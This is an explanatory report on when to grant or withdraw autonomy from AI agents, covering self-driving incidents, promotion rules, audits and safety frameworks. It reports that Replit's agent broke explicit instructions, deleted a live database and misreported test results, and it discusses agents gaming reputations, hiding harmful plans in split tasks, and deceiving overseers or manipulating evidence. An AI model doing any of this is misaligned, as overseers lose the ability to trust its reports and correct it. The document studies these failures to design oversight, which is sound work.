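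Teams can therefore use these cases to learn what kinds of failure happen and which checks miss them, but not to estimate how likely their own agents are to fail.

### Warning signs in a system's behaviour

The table lists warning signs that appeared in the system's behaviour in these cases. It omits signs that reviewers have stopped looking, such as near-universal approval, because those need different checks.

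| Warning sign | Case that shows it | Early or late |
|---|---|---|
| Near misses before harm | Waymo's cars entered work zones without hitting anyone | Early |
| Failures grouped in unfamiliar conditions | Waymo's cars had trouble with work zones and floods | Early |
| Not stopping to ask | Cruise's car asked for help and moved without waiting | Early, if the first occasion is harmless |
| Repeated breaches of explicit instructions | Replit's agent went on making changes that Lemkin had forbidden | Early, while the changes are small |
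| Inaccurate reports of its own actions | Replit's agent misreported test results before the deletion, and the chance of recovery after it | Early or late |
| Repairs that do not stop recurrence | Waymo's cars entered closures again after the June update | Late |
| Harm that cannot be undone | Cruise's car dragged a pedestrian | Late |

Early signs are the most useful, but only if someone records them. The cameras in newly licensed teenagers' cars did this by recording near misses. The equivalent for a coding agent is a record of commands that a reviewer or classifier blocked, changes that someone had to reverse, and work outside its assigned folder or account.

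Grouping these records by condition often reveals more than counting them. When all 13 incidents over millions of miles involve freeway construction, they point to a particular gap, even though the total may look negligible. A team can then restrict the agent only in that condition. This works only if the team notes the circumstances each time, such as an unusually long job or an unfamiliar database.

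An agent that doesn't stop to ask is dangerous because people lose the chance to catch its other mistakes. But a car that waits for help blocks the lane, and an agent that waits for a reply can lose an afternoon of work. Complaints about these delays give developers a reason to make the system stop less often, as Cruise may have done, but they should first check what the stops were preventing.

Inaccurate reports deserve a faster response than their immediate harm alone would justify, because overseers rely on reports to find other problems. Once an agent has invented a test result, the team can no longer safely use its summaries to count near misses or confirm repairs, and has to rely on logs that the agent cannot write to. In the Cruise case, the false report came from the company and not from the car, but the regulator was likewise unable to judge the danger from what it had been told.

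### One-off faults and reasons to withdraw autonomy

A serious failure sometimes justifies only a temporary loss of autonomy. In October 2021, a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign less than three seconds after its automated driving system shut down. According to the California Assembly, tiny rounding errors had caused the software to treat its location data as wrong. The DMV quickly revoked the company's permit. Pony.ai found and corrected the faulty code, and NHTSA accepted the repair. By late 2022, the DMV had let the company test again, but only with a safety driver.

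This fault, which affected three cars, looks like a one-off because the company could name the cause, correct it and explain why the correction would work. Withdrawing the permit during the search for the cause still made sense, since nobody knew at first how narrow the problem was. The number of recalls is a poor guide here. June's recall was the sixth for Waymo's fleet, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*, but a recall of driverless cars can be just a software update, and a company that looks hard for faults will have more recalls.

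The case for withdrawing autonomy is stronger when the same failure returns after a repair. It suggests that the developer misunderstood the cause or fixed only some of the situations that lead to it. Waymo's June update was supposed to help its cars recognise work zones, give them more weight against other hazards and slow down when in doubt. It also improved their response to emergency vehicles in construction zones. After the November incidents, another assurance from Waymo was worth less than the first, and the DMV reasonably asked for proof before letting the cars back. (Formal rules for demoting a system have to define how many recurrences are too many.)

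A single event can be enough warning if it shows that a basic safeguard is missing and the next failure could kill someone. Cruise's software allowed its car to drive on after a collision without a person's approval, even though the car could not reliably detect a person underneath it. This was dangerous even if the situation rarely arose.

Autonomy should be withdrawn everywhere the same failure could occur. The Cruise car that dragged the pedestrian was operating under Cruise's deployment permit, but the DMV also suspended driverless testing because the test cars might have responded in the same way. If a team's agent deletes a live table in one project, the team should remove the agent's permission to delete live tables in every project where it runs.

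## Rules for granting and withdrawing autonomy, and the evidence they require

Several recent papers propose rules that set in advance what evidence justifies giving an agent more autonomy and what evidence justifies withdrawing it. Without written conditions, a team that has removed an agent's permission to delete live tables may later decide whether to restore it based on how busy the team is that week.

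### Levels of autonomy and rules for moving between them

Descriptions of autonomy levels leave open most questions about when to grant or withdraw autonomy and what evidence to require. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* describes what the user does at each of five levels. At the fourth, the user approves consequential actions and supplies things such as passwords when the agent gets stuck. At the fifth, the user can only read activity logs and press an emergency off-switch. The essay treats the level as a design decision, so a good track record does not by itself move an agent up.

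The essay suggests finding an agent's level with a test it calls an assisted evaluation. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it doesn't reach a chosen success rate, a person gives approvals in the next round, then advice, and so on until it does. The agent's level is determined by the least involvement it needs to reach that rate. However, this measures how much help the agent needs to succeed but not how much damage its failures cause. If the required success rate were 90%, an agent that completed nine of ten tasks alone would count as fully autonomous, even if it caused serious harm in the tenth.

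*A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* describes four stages, from agents that only advise to agents that act alone within set policies, and bases progress on "demonstrated reliability". It gives no figure for how reliable an agent must be or over how many cases, so two teams could both follow it and promote the same agent a year apart.

### The Digital Apprentice

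In *The Digital Apprentice*, Travis Weber and Rohit Taneja try to supply the missing rules. Their agent has a separate autonomy tier for each skill, so it might answer routine questions alone while a person still approves every refund.

| Tier | What the agent may do | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-L0, observe only | Watch people work and form hypotheses | Reviews the agent's hypotheses |
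| L0, sandbox | Write isolated drafts | Reviews every draft before it takes effect |
| L1, draft | Produce outputs intended for use | Approves each output before it has outside effects |
| L2, autonomous | Do the task alone under continuous monitoring | Steps in only for exceptions |

After an observation period, a person's authorization is enough to move the agent from observing to the sandbox. Later promotions depend on the correction rate, which is the share of outputs that a person had to correct. The team calculates it over a window, a fixed number of consecutive outputs. If a window has 100 outputs and reviewers correct six, the rate is 6%. The agent moves up a tier if it meets these conditions:

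- The correction rate is lower than it was three windows earlier.
- The rate is at or below a set limit.
- If the team has a validated program for scoring quality, enough outputs in the window reach its passing score.
- A person records an authorization.

Demotion happens automatically when the correction rate rises above a separate limit, or when the agent's work looks too different from what it has handled before. To return to its previous level, the agent has to meet all the conditions for promotion again.

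An agent that needed no corrections from the start can never meet the requirement to improve, because its correction rate cannot fall below zero. But an agent that needs corrections in a steady 3% of outputs would appear to improve about 40% of the time by chance, if each window has 100 outputs. A team could sensibly waive the requirement for an agent that is already well below the limit.

Weber and Taneja work at Pheo, which makes software for controlling what agents may do and so stands to gain if more companies adopt such rules. Their pilot compared ways of producing and selecting answers to 40 to 60 prompts, with one AI model writing the answers and another scoring them. The average score rose from 0.717 to 0.957 once the system had material on how a particular professional works. No agent was promoted or demoted, so the pilot did not test the promotion rule. The paper also leaves each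 team to choose the size of the windows and the limits on the correction rate.

### What the correction rate leaves out

Suppose an agent's correction rates over four windows are 12%, 9%, 6% and 3%, and the limit is 4%. The last rate is below the limit and below the rate three windows earlier, so a manager may authorise the promotion.

The correction rate includes only the errors that reviewers catch. The team can estimate how many errors reviewers miss by running seeded checks, which place known errors among the real outputs and count how many the reviewers find. If reviewers find only 40% of them, a 3% correction rate implies a true error rate near 7.5% (3 ÷ 0.4), and the promotion fails.

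The apparent improvement may not be real either. An agent that made errors in 15% of its outputs throughout would produce the same four correction rates if its reviewers caught 80% of errors in the first window, then 60%, 40% and 20%. A team therefore needs seeded checks in every window, not just before a promotion. *The Digital Apprentice* acknowledges that a low correction rate may come from complacency and recommends periodic seeded checks, but its promotion formula doesn't include their results. The formula could include them by dividing the correction rate by the share of seeded errors that reviewers caught.

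This calculation assumes that the seeded errors are as hard to spot as real ones. If reviewers find 40% of the seeded errors but only 20% of the real ones, the agent's true error rate is 15%. If they find 80% of the real ones, it is 3.75%, which is low enough to promote the agent.

Airports have the same difficulty. Many use software that inserts images of bombs, guns or knives into X-ray pictures of passengers' bags, partly to identify security officers who miss too many. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that some of these images look unrealistic, which could make the checks less useful. An officer who has learned to recognise the fakes may still miss a real knife. In code review, an invented error is probably easier to find than a mistake in code that an agent has written to look plausible. The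 agent's own past errors are better errors to plant, as long as the team includes both those that reviewers caught and those they missed.

Gan and Gan (2026) point out in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* that seeded checks cover only the kinds of error somebody thought to plant. They also use a mathematical model to show why the detection rate alone can mislead. In one scenario, equally skilled reviewers catch 21.5% of errors if they wrongly reject 5% of good work, but 50.6% if they wrongly reject 20%. A team should therefore count wrongly rejected outputs as well, because a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every seeded error.

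Estimating reviewers' detection rate takes more than a few seeded errors. If reviewers catch 20 out of 50, their true detection rate could be between about 28% and 54%. The agent's error rate in the example would then be between 5.6% and 11%, and that range doesn't account for chance variation in the 3% figure. Fifty seeded errors are enough to reject this promotion, but they would not settle a closer case.

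When both people and an AI monitor check the work, the team needs to know what gets past both. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring the share of deliberately planted flaws that both miss. Testing each separately is not enough, because if each misses 20% of flaws, both could miss 4% if their mistakes are unrelated, or 20% if they miss the same flaws.

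### How many clean cases a promotion needs

Even if reviewers catch every failure, a short clean record is weak evidence that an agent is reliable. An agent that fails in 1% of cases has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 independent cases without a failure, so 300 clean cases rule out failure rates above about 1% with 95% confidence. After n clean cases, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n at the same confidence level. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication in more than 30 cases.

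A failure rate of 1% would mean 100 failures in 10,000 actions. The agent's actual rate may be much lower, but 300 cases are too few to show that.

Taneja and Weber, who wrote *The Digital Apprentice*, address this problem in a later paper, *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026). They criticise the common practice of letting an agent act alone after ten clean approvals, because ten clean cases can't rule out a failure rate as high as 25.9%. They propose that each organisation decide what failure rate it can accept for a type of action, then calculate from that how many clean cases to require.

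In their scheme, the cases must be consecutive, and one rejection resets the count to zero. The table gives their figures for the length of the run and the average number of approvals an agent needs to complete it. The last column applies their formula to a better agent.

| Failure rate to rule out | Example of work | Clean cases in a row | Average approvals if the agent fails at exactly this rate | Average approvals if it fails a fifth as often |
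|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Documentation and tests | 29 | 202 | 40 |
| 5% | Ordinary shell commands | 59 | 392 | 81 |
| 2% | Business logic | 149 | 965 | 204 |
| 0.5% | A stricter standard | 598 | 3,807 | 819 |

The larger figures, which Taneja and Weber treat as the number of approvals their method requires, are for an agent that fails exactly as often as the limit allows. The rule is supposed to keep such an agent out. A much better agent would qualify with about a fifth as many approvals.

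The larger figures instead point to a weakness in resetting the count. An agent that fails 5% of the time will eventually have 59 clean cases in a row by luck, after an average of 392 approvals. An agent that fails 10% of the time will too, after an average of about 5,000. The 95% confidence applies to a single attempt, while this rule allows as many attempts as the agent needs. A team can avoid the problem by choosing the number of cases in advance and counting all of them. To rule out a 5% failure rate, it could require no failures in 59 cases or at most one in 93. Taneja and Weber mention a statistical method that would keep the whole record after a rejection, but they prefer the reset because an auditor can verify it by counting.

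A minimum period is a poor substitute for a minimum number of cases. *HAIF* (Bara, 2026), a set of rules for teams that work with AI, recommends at least three work cycles (two weeks each in Bara's example) before an agent's first promotion to more autonomy, five before the second and eight before the third. A team that gives an agent five tasks of one kind per cycle would have 15 cases after three cycles, too few to rule out a failure rate of 18%. Before the third promotion, people check only a sample of the work, starting at 20%. At that rate, a person would have checked only eight tasks after eight cycles, too few to rule out a failure rate of 31%. Bara also requires error rates below a threshold and no critical errors, but describes the recommended numbers as estimates that still need testing.

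The confidence level also applies to one type of action at a time. If an agent had to earn 100 separate permissions and its failure rate was exactly at the limit for each, it would earn about five of them on the first attempt by luck. Even when a bound is correct, failures accumulate over many actions. Taneja and Weber calculate that an agent with a 0.5% failure rate has a 99.3% chance of at least one failure in 1,000 actions.

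### When clean cases mislead

The 3/n rule assumes that the cases are independent. Suppose 300 clean cases consist of 30 customers' requests, each handled ten times with small variations. If an agent that gets a request right once will nearly always get its variations right, the 300 cases provide only about as much evidence as 30 independent ones, and the upper limit is close to 10% instead of 1%. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) examines how much such dependence weakens the evidence from successful tests. A team can reduce the problem by counting different customers, projects or faults instead of individual actions.

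Rare disasters usually don't appear in the record. A failure that happens once in 10,000 cases has a 97% chance of not appearing in 300 cases, and ruling out a failure rate that high at 95% confidence takes about 30,000 clean cases. The rule also treats all failures alike, so a misspelt heading counts as much as a deleted database. A team must therefore also consider how much it could lose.

In Taneja and Weber's system, 13 of the 33 types of action always need a person's approval, including destructive commands, access to credentials and the release of software to users. They argue that a clean record can't make an irreversible action reversible. This rule means nobody has to estimate the probability of a disaster that has never happened.

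The tasks may also change. If 290 of the 300 clean cases were documentation edits and ten were database changes, the record supports autonomy for documentation. For databases, the limit is again 25.9%, because the team has only ten clean cases. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* excludes evidence that has expired, has been contradicted or does not apply to the permission in question. Evidence from a sandbox (an isolated copy where the agent can do no harm) counts only if the team has stated beforehand when it carries over to the live system. Tests on a database of 200 invented customers, for example, may not reveal what an agent does with two million real ones.

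Finally, the record comes from work that people reviewed, so it may reflect the reviewer's performance rather than the agent's. Taneja and Weber know of no way to calculate from approvals alone how often the agent would fail without review.

### Trust after a model update

A new model version is a different system, even if its name, instructions and tools stay the same. If an agent handled 300 cases cleanly on the old version, those cases don't count towards the new version's record. Similarly, Waymo drove many of its miles with software it no longer uses.

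Starting again from nothing would be the most cautious rule, but it may be impractical. If a promotion requires 300 cases and the agent handles 20 a week, collecting them takes 15 weeks. A developer that releases a new version every three months would cut every trial short. Managers would then be tempted to ignore the reset.

The previous version's record may still be of some use, since a new version often resembles it. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* describes earlier work on systems that replace an older system or move to a new environment. The approach, called conservative Bayesian inference, allows an assessor to count old evidence if they can justify doing so. The assessor starts from the few beliefs they can defend, such as how likely the new system is to be at least as reliable as the old one, and then draws the most pessimistic conclusion consistent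 with those beliefs and the test results.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes a simpler system, in which an outside body would issue a certificate stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. A change to the model, the tools or the environment could invalidate the certificate, and the developer would then have to reapply, with a faster procedure for minor changes. *Soei* has the team rerun a fixed set of test tasks for each type of work after a change, as part of its process for automatic demotions.

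Rerunning old tasks is fast because the team already knows what a good result looks like. If the new version produces the same result as the old one in 280 of 300 tasks, a person needs to examine only the other 20. But the old tasks can't show how the new version will handle kinds of work the agent hasn't done before. A more capable version may also take steps the old one never attempted, such as carrying out a database migration instead of describing it.

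A reasonable compromise is to move the agent down one tier when the model changes, rerun the old tasks, and then require a shorter series of new cases under review. Thirty cases without a failure would show only that the failure rate is probably below about 10%, so the team would be relying on the rerun and the similarity between versions for any further assurance. This may be acceptable for documentation but not for payments.

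These rules only work if the team knows when the system has changed. The team should use a fixed model version instead of accepting automatic updates, and record changes to instructions and tools. Agents that can change themselves make this harder. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) describes a five-level design for agents that repair computer networks. At the highest level, the agent may revise its own operating procedures based on results. Each revision changes the system that was approved, so the revisions need their own tests.

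### What random audits add

Once an agent works alone, the correction rate no longer measures its errors. At the top tier that *The Digital Apprentice* describes, people step in only for exceptions, so an agent could get worse while its recorded corrections fell to zero. A random audit of finished outputs lets the team measure the failure rate of work that nobody reviewed beforehand, which Taneja and Weber could not get from approvals.

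Audits are useful before a promotion too, because they measure real errors that reviewers missed. In the example with the 7.5% error rate, reviewers correct three outputs in every 100 and miss about 4.5 errors among the other 97. A second, more careful reviewer who checks 200 approved outputs should therefore find about nine errors. If she finds 20, the seeded errors were probably easier to spot than real ones, and if she finds two, they were probably harder. This method assumes that the second reviewer catches nearly everything, but not that seeded errors are as hard to spot as real ones.

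The sample of agents' work that people review has to be drawn at random from all records, including those that AI monitors don't flag. According to Pistillo and colleagues, monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 records of agents' work each week, and people read about 50 of these. Reading flagged records shows how often the monitors raise false alarms, but not what they fail to flag.

At that scale, even random audits would miss a great deal. The flags amount to one or two in every thousand records, which implies at least 50 million records a week. If people read 50 random records a week for a year and found nothing wrong, the upper limit on the error rate would still be about 0.1%, or more than 50,000 bad records a week. Random audits are therefore good at detecting fairly common errors, but rare ones require targeted monitoring and limits on what agents can do.

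The number of audited outputs matters more than the percentage. Bara suggests that teams without past data start by checking 20% of an agent's work. For 50 outputs, that means ten checks, which provide very little evidence. For 10,000 outputs, checking only 5% gives 500 cases and, if all are correct, an upper limit of 0.6% on the error rate. In Bara's fictional example of the problem with small samples, a team checks two of an agent's unit tests (short programs that test other code) and finds them correct, but a test outside the sample is faulty.

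*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that companies record the number of defects in randomly selected AI outputs, along with whether a person had reviewed each output, how much AI had helped with the review, how serious each defect was and how long it took to find. Recent work tends to look better than it is because some of its defects haven't been found yet. If a typical defect takes two months to appear, a team that gives an AI system more autonomy based on last month's outputs will miss most of the defects in them.

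### Withdrawing autonomy

A demotion rule has to respond quickly when an agent gets worse, but not to every unlucky week. Suppose an agent's true error rate is 3%, and a team checks its outputs in windows of 100 and demotes it whenever more than 4% are wrong. The team would wrongly demote this agent in about one window out of six. Raising the limit to 6% would reduce that to about one in 32, and an agent whose error rate had risen to 10% would still have an 88% chance of exceeding the limit in the first window. This is a good reason for *The Digital Apprentice* to have separate limits for promotion and demotion.

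However, the window fills slowly when people check only a sample. If the team audits 20% of outputs, filling a 100-check window takes 500 outputs, and an agent with a 10% error rate makes about 50 errors in that time. Serious errors therefore need a faster rule. Bara's rules demote an agent immediately after one critical error, but demote it for ordinary errors only if they exceed the limit for two cycles in a row. Any team member can demote the agent without approval.

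Bara also requires a demotion when the team no longer has time to check the agent's work properly. This guards against the early withdrawal seen in some parents of troubled teenagers. The rule will be unpopular because a lower tier requires more checking from a team that is already short of time. The team would have to give the agent less work.

Under the rules in *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale*, an agent loses autonomy for one type of incident if its failure rate for that type exceeds a limit within a set period, but keeps it for the others. An agent that handles routine incidents well can therefore continue to do so alone even if it handles unusual ones poorly. But, as with Cruise's test cars, the flaw that caused the failures may also affect work the agent is still allowed to do alone.

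Demotion also returns work to people, who must still be able to do it. In the model by Gan and Gan, an organisation with a very good automated checker detects 99.3% of errors while the checker works. It has little reason to keep its reviewers in practice, so they detect only 21.5% when the checker first fails. An organisation with a less informative checker detects 86.8% of errors in normal operation and 75.0% when the checker fails. These figures are calculated from assumed costs and rates of forgetting, not measured, but they show how better automation could leave reviewers less able to take over when it fails.

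Some professions require a minimum amount of practice for this reason. Gan and Gan describe the American rule for nuclear reactor operators, who must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter. Those who fall short need 40 hours under supervision before resuming. A software team could likewise require anyone listed as a fallback reviewer to have reviewed a certain number of changes without AI help in the past three months.

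### Google DeepMind's approach to delegation

The rules so far suit a team that supervises its own agents. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), by Google DeepMind researchers, considers a wider market in which people and AI agents hand tasks to agents they have never worked with. It proposes that an agent's authority should depend on its reputation, a verifiable record of its past work for others. Agents with a poor reputation would have compulsory oversight and limits on the value of their transactions, while those with a good one would work with little intervention. The paper gives no numerical threshold for moving between the two.

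Relying on an agent's reputation would reduce the time needed to gather the evidence *The Digital Apprentice* requires, but make that evidence harder to trust. A single supervisor may need months to see 300 cases of one skill, while an agent with many clients could complete thousands in a week. However, those clients may have given it different tasks and checked the results less carefully. Tomašev and colleagues also warn that an agent could improve its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk work. They suggest replacing a single score with separate credentials for particular skills, issued by reputable organisations. These credentials resemble the separate tiers in *The Digital Apprentice*.

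Their treatment of permissions is more distinctive. A trusted agent may have standing permission for routine work that people can undo, but for high-stakes work it gets access only for the duration of a task and, where appropriate, only after a person has approved it. This access ends even if nobody notices a problem, whereas in *The Digital Apprentice* autonomy lasts until something triggers a demotion. Temporary access seems better for actions that are both dangerous and rare, because an agent may never do enough of them to build a meaningful record.

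The framework is also meant to reduce how much trust a task requires. If nobody can check a task's result, the person or agent delegating it should divide it into smaller parts until someone can check each one. A program might be easier to verify as ten functions, each with its own tests, than as one finished product. But the whole can still be bad even if every part is correct, and the paper acknowledges that someone could hide a harmful plan by splitting it into tasks that look harmless.

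When an agent's reputation drops suddenly or a monitor detects suspicious behaviour, the system would immediately cancel the agent's permissions and any it had passed to other agents. An ordinary team needs the same precaution, because demoting a coding agent does not stop a helper agent from using a password the coding agent gave it.

Tomašev and colleagues expect agents in such a market to compete on price and speed, which gives them a reason to skip expensive checks. They therefore want a minimum set of compulsory checks for work such as financial transactions and handling health data, even for agents with excellent reputations.

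## Arguments over whether more capable systems need less oversight or more

AI developers' own safety plans call for stronger safeguards as their systems become more capable, although many people expect AI systems to need less checking as they improve, as trainees do. Requiring checks on agents with excellent reputations makes sense only if a good record isn't enough reason to drop the checks.

### The case for less oversight

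A better system makes fewer mistakes, so a reviewer finds fewer errors per check. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems could reproduce research results about 20% of the time in 2024, and that 15 months later they had come close to the maximum score on the same benchmark. Suppose a reviewer spends ten minutes on each output and catches every error. She finds an error every 50 minutes on average if one output in five is wrong, but only every 17 hours, almost, if one in 100 is wrong, and few people stay alert for that long.

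Human reviewers also struggle to keep up with the amount of work. By June 2026, according to Fortune (2026), Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, and the company's engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports that Claude's share was over 90% by September. The amount of code is a crude measure of output, but people would need roughly eight times as many hours to review all of it as carefully as before.

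Some human overseers add very little protection. In Anthropic's study of dangerous commands, testers rejected only six of the 116 that its classifier missed. Paying people to review commands is hard to justify if they almost never stop any, although a team could give them better information and fewer decisions instead of removing them.

These arguments are based on the number of errors and leave out how much damage each one does. Open Magazine's *Anthropic Warns AI Could Soon Design Its Own Successor, Raising Control Concerns* reports that the length of task AI systems can finish alone doubles about every four months, which means an eightfold increase in a year. If teams lengthen the tasks they give agents at the same rate, a single error could spoil eight times as much work.

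### Safeguards that tighten as capability rises

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a safety framework, which is a developer's published plan for preventing its AI systems from causing a catastrophe. It lists capabilities that call for stronger safeguards and, for each one, describes what a developer should be able to argue convincingly.

| What the AI system can do | What the developer should be able to argue |
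|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Individuals and small teams won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model |
| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Even well-funded groups won't become much more likely to do so |
| Act autonomously and deceive people to some extent, in places where people rely on it heavily | The system won't carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely |
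| Automate or dramatically speed up research, including AI research | Neither states nor the company's own staff could use the system for a catastrophe, and it is unlikely to cause one by itself |

The sabotage threshold shows most clearly why a more capable system can need more oversight. Anthropic expects the developer's safety argument to be fairly simple at first, because the developer can point to things the system can't do. If the system can't deceive its overseers, the developer doesn't need to show that it won't. Once it can, the developer has to rely on monitoring, code review, restricted access and evidence that the system has no tendency to deceive. By the time AI systems automate research, they may also be doing much of the analysis behind the risk assessment, so Anthropic wants assessors to consider whether AI systems have manipulated the evidence.

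Many of these safeguards, such as protection against theft and filters against misuse, are directed at people rather than at an AI system's actions. This is one reason Anthropic can stop asking Claude Code users to approve each command and still plan tighter controls on its own AI research without contradicting itself. An approval prompt is mostly useful against ordinary mistakes, such as deleting the wrong folder, while the framework concerns catastrophes.

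Anthropic's commitment to tighten its safeguards is weaker than it used to be. Its earlier policy required it to upgrade them when a model reached certain thresholds. In February 2026, Semafor reported, the company dropped its pledge to pause development if its models' capabilities far outstripped safety research. The current policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends to the whole industry, and it doesn't promise that Anthropic will follow those recommendations if other developers don't. The company argues that if only careful developers paused, the least careful ones would set the pace. It does promise to delay development as needed if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. How much Anthropic tightens its safeguards may therefore depend on its competitors as well as on its own models.

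### The threshold for AI-accelerated research

Anthropic considers the research threshold met in either of two cases. In the first, its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. In the second, it observes or expects AI capabilities improving at twice the rate they would without significant help from AI, automation is plausibly a large part of the reason, and the trend seems likely to lead to even faster progress.

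Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. A company progressing at double the rate would make two of those gains in a year, for an 81-fold gain.

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic stated in a stock-market filing that it had met this threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company as basing this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, in its report on a new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had concluded with some uncertainty that the model did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the report is about a single model, while the filing is about where the research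 is going.

The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published five days before the filing. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data on models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

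The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, depending on the method used to analyse the benchmarks, and including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's margin of error as about 1.3 to 3. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how well it supports the conclusion.

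With so much uncertainty, nobody can say exactly when Anthropic crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's models had done so by July 15. According to Zinner, METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold. The difference between 1.97 and the threshold of 2 is tiny compared with the margin of error. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, so meeting the threshold is a warning about the speed of research and doesn't show that current models are dangerous.

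When AI systems improve faster, the people overseeing them have less time to understand each new one. If models improve twice as fast, a safety test is about as outdated after six months as it used to be after a year. In the filing, Anthropic warns that it "may lose visibility across certain processes" as Claude does more of the company's research.

Faster research also makes human review more expensive. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working if AI has doubled the company's overall progress:

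1. Progress comes from both better algorithms and more computing power. If AI speeds up only the algorithms, they have to improve about two to three times as fast to double the total.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of two to three, or about four to nine.
3. Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises the figure to perhaps ten.

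Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, calls the tenfold figure very uncertain. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12-fold. If research is now ten times faster, an hour's wait for a human reviewer delays as much research as a ten-hour wait did before. The company therefore has a growing incentive to skip such reviews while its own framework calls for more safeguards.

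Anthropic's decision to act on a forecast is sensible because, by its own account, it has previously noticed such an acceleration only afterwards, and benchmark results come in only after the research that produced them. A forecast would be a poor reason to remove oversight, though, because loosening it too early usually does more harm than tightening it too early.

One planned safeguard is what Anthropic calls an "eyes on everything" state, in which the company would log all critical AI-development activity and use AI to search the logs for security threats and concerning behaviour by people or AI systems. This would cover more activity than people could read themselves. But people already read only a tiny fraction of the records that Anthropic's monitors flag, so oversight could expand while people give each action less attention.

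### What a check is worth

A simple calculation can show when each side is right. A check pays for itself when:

error probability × catch rate × loss per error > cost of the check

The catch rate is the share of errors that the reviewer finds. The first row of the table covers a small task. The second covers a larger task, which a more capable agent does with a tenth of the errors. In the third row, the agent does the same large task, but the work has become too difficult for the reviewer to follow.

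| Task | Error probability | Loss per error | Catch rate | Value of the check | Expected loss from uncaught errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small task | 2% | $500 | 0.8 | $8 | $2 |
| Large task | 0.2% | $50,000 | 0.8 | $80 | $20 |
| Large task the reviewer can't follow | 0.2% | $50,000 | 0.05 | $5 | $95 |

Suppose a check takes ten minutes of an expensive reviewer's time and so costs $20. The team should drop the check for the small task, as supporters of tapering would advise, but keep it for the large one. The agent makes far fewer errors on the large task, but each error costs 100 times as much, so the check is worth ten times as much there.

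In the third case, the check is again worth less than it costs, since dropping it would save $20 and add only $5 in expected losses. The team would be right to drop it, but that would not mean the work had become safe, because the expected loss from uncaught errors has already risen from $20 to $95.

The team has better options than keeping a useless check or working without one. It could pay $60 for a specialist with good testing tools, which would be worthwhile if she caught 80% of errors. It could also reduce the loss from each error. If a backup limited that loss to $500, the expected loss would be $1 even without a check. If neither option is possible, the team should consider whether having the agent do the task is worth an expected loss of about $100.

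The calculation depends on error rates that are hard to establish. By the 3/n rule, ruling out an error rate above 0.2% takes about 1,500 cases without an error, checked by reviewers who can recognise one. General capability tests may not help much either. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. An earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, could work on tasks of at least 16 hours, which was near the limit METR could measure without new tasks.

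Averages also don't show whether a company can absorb a loss. A large company can treat a 0.2% chance of losing $50,000 as a cost of $100. For a small firm that the same loss would bankrupt, the check is worth more than the formula implies.

### Where the comparison with learners fails

A teacher who marks an algebra test knows the answers, so she still catches most mistakes even if her pupils improve quickly. People who oversee AI systems may catch fewer mistakes as the systems outpace them. In the weak-to-strong experiments, student models trained by weaker supervisors fell further short of their potential.

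Teachers can sometimes still assess pupils who have overtaken them. A running coach is usually slower than the athletes but can time them with a stopwatch, and a doctoral supervisor who no longer follows the details of a student's thesis can send it to other experts. Overseers of AI systems can similarly check work when they have a good test of the result, such as whether a program runs faster. Strategic advice that takes years to prove right or wrong is much harder to check. The only available experts may then be other AI systems, including copies of the one that gave the advice, which may share its mistakes.

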